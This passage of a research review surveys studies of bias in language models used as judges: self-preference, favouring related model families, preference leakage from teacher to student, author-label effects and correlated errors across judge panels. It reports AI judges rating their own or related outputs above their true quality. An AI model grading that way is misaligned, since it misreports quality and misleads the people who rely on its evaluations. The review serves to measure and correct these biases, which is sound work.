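Developers now often have one language model, known as a judge, score the output of another. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality justifies. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for it with yes-or-no criteria that software can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

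ratio = wrong passes for the judge's own answers / wrong passes for unrelated models' answers

where both quantities are rates. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failure if it was their own. On programming tasks, GPT-5's ratio was 20. It was also the most accurate judge there, at 97%, so the high ratio probably owes something to how rarely it passed other models' faulty code.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. But some models graded their own answers more strictly, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own answers about 29% less often than those of unrelated models. HealthBench has no independent right answers for these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference.

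Other researchers think that much of the measured self-preference is ordinary confusion. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers to it is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies with a control for this. Where the judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, and one Gemma 2 model chose its own inferior answers 22.9 percentage points more often than other models' inferior answers.

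The control makes self-preference look smaller and less general than the first studies suggested. But three months later, Pombal and colleagues also controlled for item difficulty and judge quality, and still found self-preference.

A judge can also favour answers from other models in its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same families, but never their own answers. Qwen's answers were the best, so a Qwen judge could prefer them without being biased. The study therefore compared how well Qwen answers did with a Qwen judge and with the other judges. They won 62.0% of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

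The effect didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for blind human judgements of quality. Familiarity seems to explain much of it. The model judges found text from their own model family easier to predict, and adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%. The models date from 2024, and their verdicts were unstable. Swapping the order of two answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of cases.

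### Preference leakage

Annotation projects are closer to the case where a teacher model judges its own student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean the advantage a student gets when the judge is related to the model that wrote its training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and had the three teachers judge the students against each other.

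Their score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both teachers:

leakage = (own teacher's rate − average rate) / average rate

The score averages this over the two students. If the students are equally good, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other's teacher does. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6%, or win rates of about 62% and 38%. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect doesn't appear for every pair of models.

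Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the data.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer in 82.4% of cases. The students had evidently picked up features of their teachers' writing. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features cut the GPT-and-Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting had a similar effect. The bias was strongest on subjective questions, so judgements about offence may be especially prone to it.

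These students wrote whole answers. A student that outputs only "offensive" or "harmless" has no style for a judge to favour, but its score can still rise if it makes the same mistakes as the judge. A student that writes explanations, as CHARM does, could score higher for both reasons if a GPT model judged it.

### What happens when the judge knows the author

Telling a model judge who wrote something can change its rating. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 blog posts with no author named, the right author named, or a wrong author named. False names moved the models' votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points and their quality ratings by up to 12. Posts generally did better under Claude's name and worse under Gemini's.

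That study was small, and real names can also carry a reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided names in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate the selections. Because no model wrote any text, the judges had no writing style to recognise. With the author hidden, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

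Judges rated a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". All ten judges showed this effect. The true author made almost no difference. Under the "own" label, selections the judge had actually made averaged 4.92, and other models' selections averaged 4.91.

Choosing story elements is very different from moderating posts, so the effect may not be the same size there. But the result is a good reason not to ask a model to check "your explanation" of a post, since leaving out who wrote the explanation has no downside.

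### Using different model families

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, recommend reserving one model family for judging, or having several models vote and ignoring any vote from a model related to the system under test. Li and colleagues' results support choosing a judge that isn't closely related to that system. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced between the families.

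Removing favouritism doesn't remove shared mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, n is 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the test deliberately included items on which people disagree.

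*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise reports that judges from different families don't consistently make different errors. In one of its tests, 319 majority verdicts were wrong, and removing one group of judges with similar errors corrected 150 of them. Without the right answers, though, a researcher wouldn't know which group to remove.

The causes are uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that judges from different companies may share training influences, read instructions too literally, or miss unwritten conventions, but its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Some biases are common to most judges, and adding more judges can't correct a bias that they all have. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of how wordy an answer was correlated at 0.87 with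 its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

In offensive-speech detection, a majority vote among Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5 would misjudge most counterspeech that quotes hate speech in order to condemn it. In the HateCheck results described earlier, the three models wrongly flagged 94%, 77% and 85% of these texts respectively, an average of 2.56 wrong verdicts per text. A correct majority includes at most one wrong verdict and an incorrect majority at most three, so the vote would be wrong on at least 78% of the texts, however the models' errors overlap.

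### Human test sets, fixed versions and disclosure

Human reference labels are the most direct and best-tested safeguard. They exposed the inflated search scores and GPT-3.5's false alarms. Annotators need to label without seeing a model's answers, since GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. A few human labels can also help correct a judge. Li and colleagues used held-out examples to adjust a judge's scores, which reduced its bias towards related students from 17.8 to 7.3 on their measure, while changing the judge's prompt didn't help.

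The source of the test texts also matters. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models generally do better on tests they wrote themselves, in both mathematics and language understanding. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that this advantage was larger in translation when the model wrote the test sentences in a language it knew less well, because it relied on a few repetitive patterns. The advantage isn't guaranteed, since GPT-3.5 did badly on the counterfactual test even though it wrote the contexts. But a test made of human posts avoids this possible advantage, which is especially valuable in languages that models write poorly.

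Fixing the model version lets another researcher repeat a measurement, but it also preserves the model's mistakes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the models' outputs with the date of scoring, and rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. A benchmark can also keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever it adds a model. If the control scores have changed, the older results need rescoring. This check would have revealed the Perspective update, but it works only while the scorer is available. Open-weight models are safer because researchers can keep a copy.

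Disclosing which models produced the training data lets researchers spot circularity, although nobody seems to have tested whether it leads to better evaluations. Li and colleagues note that most developers don't reveal their training data, so a researcher may choose a judge without knowing that the student model was trained on output from a related model. For a dataset like COBRACORPUS, a useful record would name the model and version that wrote the statements, contexts and explanations, and state who chose the test labels. This information belongs in the dataset's documentation, not in the judge's prompt, where it could bias the ratings.
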